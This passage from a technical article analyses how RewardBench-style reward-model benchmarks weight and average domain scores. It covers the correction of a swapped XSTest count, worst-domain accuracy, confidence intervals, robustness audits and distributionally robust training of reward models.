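The four older preference sets form a fifth section, in which each set counts equally whatever its size. This section gets half the weight of the others:

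$$\text{overall} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{older sets}}{4.5}$$

Under these rules, some pairs affect the overall score much more than others. The last column shows how much the overall score rises when a reward model gets one more pair right.

| Part of RewardBench | Pairs | Weight in overall score | Points per extra correct pair |
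|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 22.2% | 0.062 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 22.2% | 0.049 |
| Safety | 740 | 22.2% | 0.030 |
| Mathematics | 447 | 11.1% | 0.025 |
| Code | 984 | 11.1% | 0.011 |
| Older sets: HHH | 221 | 2.8% | 0.013 |
| Older sets: summaries | 9,000 | 2.8% | 0.0003 |

One chat pair counts as much as 200 pairs of summaries. Weighting every pair equally would be worse, even though this ratio looks extreme. The older sets contain about 17,200 pairs and the rest of the benchmark 2,985, so the older sets would make up 85% of an equally weighted average.

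### Dropping the older sets

The half weight on the older sets is enough to decide some comparisons. One is between RM-Mistral-7B, a trained reward model, and stablelm-2-12b-chat, a chat model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The chat model's word probabilities can serve as reward scores.

| Section | RM-Mistral-7B | stablelm-2-12b-chat |
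|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Chat Hard | 58.1 | 55.5 |
| Safety | 87.1 | 82.6 |
| Reasoning | 77.0 | 89.4 |
| Older sets | 75.3 | 48.4 |
| **Overall, as published** | **79.3** | **77.4** |
| **Average of the first four** | **79.8** | **81.0** |

The first four scores add up to 319.1 for RM-Mistral and 324.1 for stablelm. Dividing by four gives the last row. Adding half the older-set score and dividing by 4.5 gives the published figures:

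$$\frac{319.1 + 37.65}{4.5} = 79.3, \qquad \frac{324.1 + 24.2}{4.5} = 77.4$$

RM-Mistral leads whenever the older sets get more than about 19% of the weight of a full section. Its advantage on those sets is typical of trained reward models. Among the 20 best open models in the paper, trained reward models score between 71% and 75% on the older sets, while DPO models score between 48% and 56%. Including the older sets therefore favors trained reward models over DPO models, based on labels that are noisier than the rest.

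The mathematics rule also affects this ranking. RM-Mistral gets 60.2% of the mathematics pairs right and about 94% of the code pairs, while stablelm gets 91.5% and 87%. With a plain per-prompt average, RM-Mistral would score 83.3% in Reasoning and stablelm 88.7%. RM-Mistral would then lead overall even without the older sets, 81.4% to 80.8%. The rule gives extra weight to the mathematics pairs, which compare a short human solution with a more detailed one by GPT-4. A reward model can choose between these by style rather than correctness, so it is hard to say which ranking deserves more trust.

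When a model has no result for one section, the weights in its overall score change, but the score doesn't show this. Lambert and colleagues list no result on the older sets for prometheus-8x7b-v2.0, a language model trained to judge answers, and its overall score of 75.3% matches the average of the other four sections. Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO ranks just below it with 74.8%, which includes 55.5% on the older sets. On the four sections that both models completed, Nous-Hermes has the higher average, 77.2% compared with 75.3%.

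### Recomputing the Safety average

Anyone with the subset scores and the number of pairs can check a published average. For RewardBench's Safety section, this check turns up an error, which is why the published Safety scores of UltraRM-13b and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat don't match the paper's own counts. For Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, the sum below takes the dangerous and offensive requests first, then the 154 should-refuse and 250 should-respond pairs from XSTest, then Do Not Answer. The per-prompt average is

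$$\frac{100(93.0)+100(83.0)+154(80.5)+250(41.6)+136(90.4)}{740} = 71.2$$

but the published Safety score is 76.3. Exchanging the two XSTest counts produces the published figure:

$$\frac{100(93.0)+100(83.0)+250(80.5)+154(41.6)+136(90.4)}{740} = 76.3$$

The same exchange reproduces, to within 0.1 points, the Safety scores of all eight models that the paper discusses in detail. Five are enough to show the pattern.

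| Reward model | Published Safety score | With the stated counts | With the counts exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92.2 | 90.5 | 92.2 |
| stablelm-2-12b-chat | 82.6 | 78.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 76.3 | 71.2 | 76.3 |
| UltraRM-13b | 54.3 | 58.0 | 54.3 |
| zephyr-7b-gemma | 52.9 | 58.2 | 52.9 |

The arithmetic alone can't show whether the counts were swapped or the two accuracy columns had the wrong headings, because either error would produce the same averages. The leaderboard's code shows that the counts were swapped. In September 2024, *Update src/constants.py* by natolambert changed the should-refuse count from 250 to 154 and the should-respond count from 154 to 250, with a comment that the earlier values had been swapped by accident.

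The mistake gave harmless prompts 21% of the Safety score instead of 34%, which helped reward models that favor refusals and hurt those that favor full replies. For each model, the published score is too high by

$$\frac{96}{740} \times (\text{should-refuse accuracy} - \text{should-respond accuracy})$$

where 96 is the difference between the two counts. Across the full results, the error reaches about nine points in either direction. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which gets 87.0% of the should-refuse pairs right and 16.8% of the should-respond pairs, has a published Safety score of 66.1% and a corrected one of 57.0%. The overall score dilutes the error, since Safety makes up only 22% of it, but that can still move a model by about two points.

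With corrected Safety scores, dropping the older sets still puts stablelm ahead of RM-Mistral, but only by 79.9% to 79.6%. Safety scores from the paper need to be recomputed before they are compared with scores calculated after the correction.

### Geometric means and average ranks

A plain average lets a high score in one domain make up for a low score in another, point for point. The geometric mean makes that harder. It multiplies the D domain scores together and takes the D-th root:

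$$G = \left(\prod_{d=1}^{D} a_d\right)^{1/D}$$

In this formula, a rise from 40% to 44% improves the result as much as one from 80% to 88%, because both are increases of a tenth. Low scores therefore pull the result down more than they do in a plain average. They lower the harmonic mean, which divides D by the sum of $1/a_d$, even more. Ranking models by their worst domain goes further, since it ignores every other score.

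On RewardBench 2, replacing the plain average with the geometric mean moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from fifth place to third. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, also a language model used as a judge, leads Gemini by 80.5% to 79.5% on the plain average but trails by 78.6% to 78.9% on the geometric mean. LMUnit loses the lead because it scores 48.8% in precise instruction following.

*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) argued for geometric or harmonic means and used them to rerank language models on four benchmarks. The rankings changed most on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of English language tests. Human test-takers, whom the leaderboards list alongside the models, rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE.

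Humans moved to first place on SuperGLUE because the list of tests changed, though, not because of the new formula. The official average covers eight tasks, on which the language model DeBERTa leads humans by 90.3 to 89.8. Shavrina and Malykh's geometric means also include two diagnostic tests. The plain average of all ten puts humans ahead by 89.4 to 88.3, while the geometric mean of the eight official tasks puts DeBERTa ahead by 89.9 to 89.1. Something similar may have happened on GLUE, because DeBERTa also has the higher geometric mean on the eight GLUE results that the paper prints.

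A geometric mean has its own problems. A score of zero in one domain makes the whole result zero. The formula also measures accuracy from 0%, although a reward model that chooses at random from four answers scores 25%. And the ranking can depend on whether the average uses accuracies or error rates. Gemini has a higher geometric mean accuracy than QRM (78.9% to 73.3%), but QRM has a lower geometric mean error rate (15.4% to 18.6%) because it makes very few errors in Safety and Focus. A plain average always gives the same ranking with either measure.

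Average rank avoids the question of scale by ranking the models in each domain and averaging their places. A lead of half a point then counts the same as a lead of 20 if no other model falls in between. This suits benchmarks whose domains use different measures, as RewardBench 2 does for Ties. But the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the table. Among the eight models with the highest headline scores on RewardBench 2, Gemini is ahead of QRM, with an average rank of 5.3 to QRM's 5.5. Among all 21 models in the paper's main results, QRM is ahead, with 10.2 to Gemini's 11.5.

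| Rule | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-domain average | 79.5% | 76.7% | Gemini |
| Per-prompt average | 80.4% | 83.0% | QRM |
| Geometric mean of accuracy | 78.9% | 73.3% | Gemini |
| Geometric mean of error (lower is better) | 18.6% | 15.4% | QRM |
| Average rank among the top 8 (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.5 | Gemini |
| Average rank among all 21 (lower is better) | 11.5 | 10.2 | QRM |

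With this much disagreement, a developer could find a reasonable-sounding rule that favors either model, so it is safer to choose the rule before seeing the scores.

### Weights from expected use

For someone who has to pick a reward model, the most defensible weights come from the job it will do. If a share $p_d$ of the answers it will score belongs to domain $d$, its expected accuracy in use is

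$$A_{\text{use}} = \sum_d p_d \, a_d$$

This assumes that the test pairs in each domain resemble the pairs the model will score there, which is often doubtful. It is still a better starting point than weighting by the number of prompts that happen to remain after a benchmark's filtering.

The weights given to each domain can change which model scores higher. If a mathematics tutor's answers were 50% mathematics, 20% factual questions, 20% exact instructions and 10% safety (invented shares), Gemini would score 81.2% and QRM 67.7%. For a general assistant with 50% factual questions, 20% Focus, 15% safety, 10% mathematics and 5% exact instructions, QRM would lead by 81.6% to 79.1%.

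Domain weights can account for how much harm an error does as well as how often the domain comes up. A wrong preference about a dangerous request can do more harm than one about the tone of an email. A developer can multiply each domain's error rate by its share of use and the estimated harm of an error, add the results, and choose the model with the lowest total. Since the harm estimates are guesses, it helps to try several plausible values and see whether the choice changes.

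Some domains may deserve no weight. Lambert and colleagues point out that many chat systems use a separate classifier to block unsafe answers. They suggest testing each component only on the sections it controls, because a reward model that never has to judge safety shouldn't lose points on safety questions.

The same reasoning applies to answers that a program can check. Gemini's advantage over QRM comes entirely from mathematics and precise instruction following. In these domains, developers can often compare a final answer with a known solution or test whether a reply follows an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u". A team that did this would need the reward model only for the other four domains, where QRM leads by 88.2% to 81.3%.

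### When the averaging rule changes the ranking

Reversals like these may be uncommon. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories, and ranked the models first with equal weight for each task and then with equal weight for each category. The rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.988. With 40 models, that is a typical shift of about two places. Rankings on VTAB, a benchmark of image recognition tasks, also barely changed with the averaging rule.

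The individual categories in GENEB still produced very different rankings. Enformer, which ranked moderately overall, came first in three categories, including detecting enhancers (stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity). A stable overall ranking is good evidence that the averaging rule matters little for that set of models, but the overall winner may not be the right choice for a particular task.

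The ranking of the 21 leading models on RewardBench 2 is less stable. The rank correlation between their equal-domain and per-prompt averages is about 0.72. The first three places stay the same, but Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from fifth to 14th and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from seventh to 20th. Leaving out those two models raises the correlation to about 0.89.

The choice of models explains part of the difference from GENEB. These 21 are the best of more than 100, and their headline scores all lie between 72.5% and 84.1%, so a shift of two or three points can move a model past several others. The ranking would look more stable if it also included much weaker models, but choosing among the best ones would be no safer.

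The Gemini models also have unusually uneven profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first of the 21 in mathematics and second in precise instruction following, but last in both Safety and Focus. By contrast, two models with the same strengths and weaknesses keep their order under almost any weights. On XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, Shavrina and Malykh found no change in the ranking. Similar profiles explain this better than the wide gaps between models that Shavrina and Malykh cited, since the top three language models were only 0.4 points apart overall and differed by less than three points in every category.

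A short calculation shows how much room there is for a reversal. Let $\delta_d$ be one model's lead over another in domain $d$, negative where it trails. Changing the weights from $w_d$ to $v_d$ changes the overall lead by

$$\sum_d (v_d - w_d)\,\delta_d$$

If the new weights move a share $\tau$ of the total from some domains to others, the lead can change by at most

$$\tau\,(\delta_{\max} - \delta_{\min})$$

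Weighting RewardBench 2's prompts equally, instead of its domains, shifts about 26% of the total weight between domains. Gemini's lead over QRM ranges from +24.7 points in one domain to −14.9 in another, so this shift could change the overall lead by up to 10.3 points (26% of the 39.6-point range). The actual change is 5.4 points, enough to reverse a 2.8-point lead.

LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b has a smaller lead over LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, about 1.5 points, but that lead varies much less across the six domains, from −0.5 to +5.6. The same change of weights moves the overall lead by 0.2 points and could have moved it by at most 1.6.

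If one model scores higher than another in every domain, no set of weights can reverse their order. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B in all six domains of RewardBench 2, by 0.6 to 16.3 points, so a developer choosing between those two does not need to choose weights.

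## Measuring the weakest domain

Worst-domain accuracy is a reward model's accuracy in the domain where it does worst:

$$a_{\text{worst}} = \min_d\, a_d$$

A weighted average of the domain accuracies can't be lower than the accuracy in the weakest domain. Someone who doesn't know what kinds of tasks a reward model will face can therefore treat that accuracy as a lower bound on overall accuracy in use, as long as the test pairs in each domain resemble the real ones.

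The idea of scoring a model by its weakest domain comes from research on classifiers that fail on particular groups of cases, where the measure is usually called worst-group accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) sorted bird photographs into four groups by bird (waterbird or landbird) and background (water or land). Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard image classifier correctly classified 97.3% of the test pictures but only 60.0% of those in its worst group, probably because it relied on the background.

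If the mix of groups can change after training, the worst case is that every example comes from the group on which the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues also warn that preparing for too wide a range of changes means preparing for implausible ones. Few products will receive requests from only one domain, so worst-domain accuracy is usually too pessimistic as a forecast and is more useful for finding a weakness.

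### Ranking by the minimum

The table ranks six of the 21 leading models on RewardBench 2 by headline score and by lowest domain score, using results from Malik and colleagues. The last column is a 95% confidence interval for the lowest score.

| Reward model | Headline score (rank) | Lowest domain score (rank) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% (1) | 66.3% (1) | 59–73% |
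| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 82.1% (2) | 54.4% (joint 4) | 47–62% |
| Databricks PGRM | 80.0% (4) | 50.6% (6) | 43–58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% (5) | 61.9% (2) | 54–69% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% (8) | 37.2% (20) | 30–45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4% (14) | 54.4% (joint 4) | 47–62% |

Ranking the models by their lowest domain score instead of their overall score moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet up ten places and QRM down twelve. But all 21 models score lowest on precise instruction following, so the new ranking is the same as ranking them on that domain alone. It depends on only 160 of the 1,865 prompts.

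A model's lowest domain score is also a better indicator of which domain is hard than of where that model is unusually weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores lowest in precise instruction following, where it ranks second, even though it ranks last in Safety and Focus.

### The margin of error in one domain

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the test's makers could have used. The standard error measures how far a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For an accuracy $\hat a$ on $n$ independent prompts, it is

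$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}$$

Skywork's 66.3% on 160 prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.663 \times 0.337}{160}} = 0.037$$

or 3.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about seven points. The margin on Skywork's headline score is only about two points.

This simple interval becomes unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. They recommend the Wilson interval, which also works near 0% and 100%:

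$$\frac{\hat a + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The intervals in the table above use the Wilson formula. With 160 prompts and a score near 60%, the Wilson interval is nearly the same as the simple one. But when a reward model gets all 28 pairs in a subset right, the simple interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 88% to 100%.

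### The lowest of several noisy scores

Picking the lowest score also introduces a bias. Suppose that a reward model is truly 80% accurate in each of six domains and that each domain has 100 prompts. Every domain score has a standard error of four points, so some will come out above 80% and others below. The lowest of six independent normal estimates falls on average 1.27 standard errors below the true value:

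$$80 - 1.27 \times 4 \approx 75$$

The reward model has no weak domain, but it appears to have one with 75% accuracy. Dividing the same 600 prompts into 24 groups of 25 would lower the expected minimum accuracy to about 63%.

The selection bias is large only when several domains have similar accuracies. QRM's lowest score is 37.2% and its next lowest is 70.0%, so chance almost certainly didn't decide which domain came last. The 37.2% therefore has practically no selection bias, though it still has a margin of error.

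Small domains are more likely to have the lowest score by chance. If five domains have 450 prompts each, a sixth has 50, and the reward model is equally accurate in all of them, the small domain will score lowest about a third of the time. If all six were the same size, it would score lowest a sixth of the time.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in measures of how unequally a model performs across groups. They divided 5,000 simulated cases into between five and 150 groups and tested six measures, including the gap between the best and worst group. All six overstated the true inequality, and more groups made the error larger. For the variance of the group scores, they subtract the part that sampling noise would produce:

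$$\hat V = \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{d}(a_d - \bar a)^2 - \frac{1}{D}\sum_d SE_d^2$$

Here $D$ is the number of domains and $\bar a$ is the average of their scores. In an invented example, six domains with 100 prompts each have scores of 74%, 78%, 79%, 81%, 83% and 85%. The variance of the scores is 15.2 squared points, and the average squared standard error is 15.9. The corrected estimate is therefore slightly negative, and Lum and colleagues round such estimates up to zero. In this example, the 11-point gap between the best and worst domains is no evidence that the domains differ.

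Bootstrapping, which resamples the test cases many times to see how much a result varies, doesn't solve this by itself. In simulations where every group had the same true accuracy, the true variance between groups was zero, but none of 1,000 ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance contained zero. Resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already present, and Lum and colleagues had to subtract both to get reliable intervals.

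On M-RewardBench, GPT-4 Turbo's best and worst languages were 3.3 points apart. If its true accuracy were the same in every language and its errors were independent across languages, chance alone would still produce a gap of about 2.7 points. The gap expected from chance is smaller than that because the languages share the same translated pairs, so the errors partly coincide. Even so, showing that Persian is a weak language for GPT-4 Turbo would require a closer test.

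Measuring the weakest domain on prompts that weren't used to find it removes the selection bias. If those prompts come from splitting the test set in half, the new score is less precise because it uses fewer prompts.

### Comparing two reward models in a weak domain

Skywork gets 106 precise instruction following prompts correct and Gemini gets 99, a lead of 4.4 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10.5 points, more than twice the lead.

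Miller recommends comparing models question by question instead. When two models find the same questions hard, much of the sampling noise affects both scores equally and cancels out:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their results. If $r$ were 0.5, the margin would shrink to about 7.4 points, still too wide to separate Skywork from Gemini.

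With right-or-wrong scoring, a comparison between two models depends only on the prompts that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If Skywork alone was right on 40 prompts and Gemini alone on 33, Skywork's seven-prompt lead could easily be luck. If the counts were eight and one, the lead would still be seven prompts, but two equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. A published table would show the same two scores in both cases, so publishing the result for each prompt would let readers check the lead.

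Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts that a comparison needs. For reward models whose scores don't vary between runs, it reduces to

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\, \frac{v}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $v$ is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a prompt. The first factor is about 7.85 for a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Miller's example uses $v = 1/9$ and a difference of three points, which requires 969 questions.

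In right-or-wrong tests, $v$ is roughly the share of prompts that exactly one of the two models gets right. If that share is 11%, Miller's example applies directly, but at 30% the test would need about 2,600 prompts. With 160 prompts at the same 30% share, it could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more.

### Adding prompts from new sources

Adding prompts to a weak domain helps little if they closely resemble the existing ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates and generates many variants of each. A small language model's scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants of each of ten templates.

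A standard formula from survey sampling, the design effect, estimates how much this kind of grouping increases the variance:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of problems per source and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for the templates. With ten problems per template, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. For coding tasks from the same software repository, $\rho$ was only about 0.04.

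The same caution applies to RM-Bench, where each of the 129 chat prompts produces nine comparisons. At 70% accuracy, treating all 1,161 comparisons as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points. If the nine results for each prompt were always the same, the standard error would be 4.0 points.

Miller accounts for these similarities with a clustered standard error, which was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. This method needs a reasonable number of sources. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates. Qiu proposes estimating $\rho$ from earlier results on other questions or models instead. To strengthen the test of a domain such as precise instruction following, a developer should write requests with new kinds of constraint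 rather than paraphrase the existing 160 prompts.

### Other measures of weakness

Several other figures can describe a reward model's weak domains, and they don't always agree. The next table compares the lowest score with three of them. "Largest shortfall" is the biggest gap in any domain between the model's score and the best score among the 21 models. The best published score is used as a substitute for the highest achievable accuracy, which nobody has measured for these domains.

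| Reward model | Lowest score | Mean of lowest two | Largest shortfall | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 72.0 | 12.2 (Mathematics) | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 68.7 | 17.9 (Focus) | 27.9 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 54.4 | 63.6 | 17.1 (Mathematics) | 42.4 |
| Databricks PGRM | 50.6 | 62.3 | 15.8 (Mathematics) | 43.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.4 | 60.8 | 23.4 (Ties) | 37.7 |
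| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 53.6 | 29.1 (Precise instruction following) | 58.6 |

The gap between a reward model's best and worst domains measures only how even its accuracy is. Gemini has the smallest gap in the table, but Skywork scores higher in five of the six domains, including both models' weakest. A developer could reduce the gap by making a reward model worse in its best domain. Noise also inflates the gap. For the evenly accurate model with six domains of 100 prompts each, the expected gap is about ten points.

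Averaging the lowest two or three scores makes the result less sensitive to luck in any one domain. A high average supports the claim that a reward model has no broad area of weakness, but it can hide a single very bad domain, as an overall average can. A model with 40% and 80% in its two lowest domains would get the same figure as one with 60% in both.

A shortfall from the ceiling shows where a model has room to improve, which helps a developer decide what training data to collect. Ranking by shortfall puts PGRM ahead of Gemini, reversing their order by lowest score. But the shortfall depends on a ceiling that may be wrong. Skywork has no shortfall in precise instruction following because no other model does better, yet it fails on a third of the prompts.

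A required minimum score for each domain is usually the best way to decide whether to use a reward model. The developer can set each minimum by how much harm errors would do and leave out domains that the reward model won't handle. For example, if programs checked both mathematics and precise instructions, QRM's lowest remaining score would be 78.5% and Gemini's 75.5%, putting QRM ahead of Gemini instead of behind it.

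Required minimums also have to allow for noise. A reward model with a true accuracy of 85% in each of six domains, tested on 100 prompts per domain, would score below a required 80% in at least one domain about a third of the time. A model whose true accuracy is slightly below the requirement can pass by luck. If passing matters for safety, the developer can require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the minimum. Only two of the 21 models, Skywork and Gemini, score above 60% in every domain. In precise instruction following, the 95% lower confidence bound on accuracy is almost exactly 60% for Skywork and about 55% for Gemini.

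Whether to correct for multiple tests depends on the claim. Testing many domains and then reporting that one of them is weak requires a stricter threshold for each test. No correction is needed to claim that every domain exceeds 60% accuracy, provided that each domain passes its own test at the 5% level. If that claim is false, at least one domain has a true accuracy of 60% or less. That domain has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that every domain passes is also at most 5%.

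### Reward Auditor: testing for lost confidence

A reward model can rank a pair of answers correctly by such a small margin that a typing error reverses the order. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with ten changes that shouldn't affect which answer is better. Five are changes to the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five are changes to the answers, including synonyms, extra length, Markdown and translation into another language.

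For each pair, they calculate the Bradley-Terry probability of the chosen answer before and after the change. Subtracting the second from the first gives the loss of confidence, $\Delta_i$. The size of the effect is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the individual losses:

$$\hat e = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta_i)}{\text{SD}(\Delta_i)}$$

A sign-flip test checks whether chance could explain the loss. It randomly reverses the signs of the $\Delta_i$ in a large number of trials, $B$, and counts the trials, $c$, that give a result at least as large as the real one. The p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. A reward model fails only if the loss is both statistically significant and larger than a tolerance set in advance.

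Running ten tests per model creates many chances of a false alarm, so Zang and colleagues adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The basic version sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $0.05k/L$, and counts the first $k$ as findings. Their version also adjusts the thresholds separately for changes to prompts and changes to answers.

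In the chat domain of RM-Bench, translation significantly reduced the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models tested. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had effect sizes of 0.55 for translation and 0.45 for synonyms, but its confidence in the correct answer rose when the answers became longer or gained Markdown. Some of the loss from synonyms may be a fault of the test, because many of RM-Bench's wrong answers differ from the correct ones by a word or two, and replacing key words could blur that difference.

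The reward models were much more stable in mathematics and code than in chat and safety. This nearly reverses the usual order by accuracy on RM-Bench, where safety is the easiest domain. One possible reason is that a model's confidence in its mathematics judgments is already low, so it can't fall much further.

A reward model can therefore be stable without being accurate. One that gave every answer the same score would have no loss from any of the ten changes. Starling-RM-34B had no significant loss from any of them in chat, but its accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard domain is only 57%, not far above chance.

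Zang and colleagues also checked whether the test predicts the effects of training. They chose five reward models with low risk on the chat tests and five with high risk, and used each to train two policies with PPO, one on clean data and one on data with similar changes. GPT-4o then compared the two policies. The policy trained on changed data tended to do worse against its clean-data counterpart when the reward model's risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Picking models from the two extremes probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is across all reward models. The comparison also measures only how much the changes harm a policy, not how good the policy is.

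### Training for the weakest domain

Training can create a weak domain while improving the others. *VERA* (2026) describes a method for updating language models that act as judges. On RewardBench 2, the updated judges beat their earlier versions in five domains. But the smaller judge fell from 81.4% to 50.4% in Safety, which the new training data did not target. An average that weights all domains equally would hide that loss if each of the other domains gained just over six points.

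Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent such failures with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, while group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $P_g$ for the data in group $g$ and $\ell$ for the loss.

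At first, group DRO didn't help a classifier trained to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. With either group DRO or ordinary training, the classifier was right on about 95% of all test pictures and 41.1% of those in its worst group. It had memorized the training pictures, so its training loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had nothing to correct. Stopping training early raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3% with group DRO, though average accuracy fell three points. With ordinary training, stopping early lowered worst-group accuracy to 25.0%.

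Group DRO can also respond to noise, because a small group may have the highest loss by chance. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem in language models learning mathematics. Ordinary training gave 33.9% accuracy in the worst group. A simple form of group DRO raised this to 37.7% but concentrated its weight on only about 12 groups. A version that corrected for noisy estimates spread its weight over about 24 groups and reached 39.6%.

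*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) applied a related method to reward models, one that needs no domain labels. In each small batch of training pairs, it shifts weight towards the pairs with the highest loss, up to a limit $\rho$ on the total weight moved (unrelated to the $\rho$ in the design effect). The table shows the RewardBench results for a reward model built on Gemma 2B, with standard errors from five training runs.

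| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5 ± 0.2 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 81.0 ± 0.2 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| Robust, $\rho = 0.2$ | 97.1 ± 0.3 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.3 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| Robust, $\rho = 0.4$ | 87.2 ± 2.6 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 71.2 ± 2.8 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |

Mandal and colleagues' robust training at $\rho = 0.2$ lowered accuracy in the weakest domain, Chat Hard, by 2.5 points, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference. They emphasize the gains in Reasoning and in the average, but the Reasoning gain is 1.9 times its standard error and the gain in the average is smaller than its standard error. The drop in worst-domain accuracy is therefore the clearest effect of the training. High-loss training pairs aren't necessarily like the pairs in the weakest test domain, and some may have wrong labels.

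Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, train generative reward models on mathematics, code and safety. They found that the domains interfere when added one at a time to ordinary mixed training. Accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs fell from 96.4% after training on mathematics alone to 94.0% once the mix included code and 92.6% once it also included safety.

The method first trains a separate specialist for each domain. A single student model then writes its own evaluations, and the specialist for the relevant domain guides it word by word. Evaluations of mathematics are much longer than the others, so mathematics supplied 63% of the training tokens, code 22% and safety 15%. Averaging over tokens would therefore give mathematics most of the influence.

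Su and colleagues correct for imbalance between domains by multiplying each domain's training signal by its target share divided by its actual share. If each domain's target share were one third, the multipliers would be about 0.5 for mathematics, 1.5 for code and 2.3 for safety.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.7% | 62.9% | 59.9% | 65.5% |
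| Without reweighting | 86.1% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.6% |
| With reweighting | 86.0% | 73.9% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

Reweighting raised the score in the weakest domain, code, by 3.4 points and left mathematics almost unchanged, but the evidence that it improved code is weak. The code score averages four test sets equally, and one of them, the code part of the JudgeBench benchmark, appears from its percentages to have only 73 pairs. Ten more correct answers on those pairs alone would raise the code average by 3.4 points.

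## Testing whether a weak domain damages the trained model

A low domain score matters only if the errors behind it change which answers users see or which answers the policy learns to write. The strongest evidence for judging a reward model by its overall score alone comes from best-of-16 sampling. Malik and colleagues compared the average RewardBench 2 scores of 113 reward models with the average quality of the answers those models picked, and found a correlation of 0.87.

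For this comparison, the open language model Tülu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (code), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (facts), IFEval (instruction following) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat). Each reward model picked one answer per question, and the researchers graded the picks as if they were Tülu's only answers. They also checked that RewardBench 2 shares no prompts with tests like these, so the correlation doesn't come from repeated questions.

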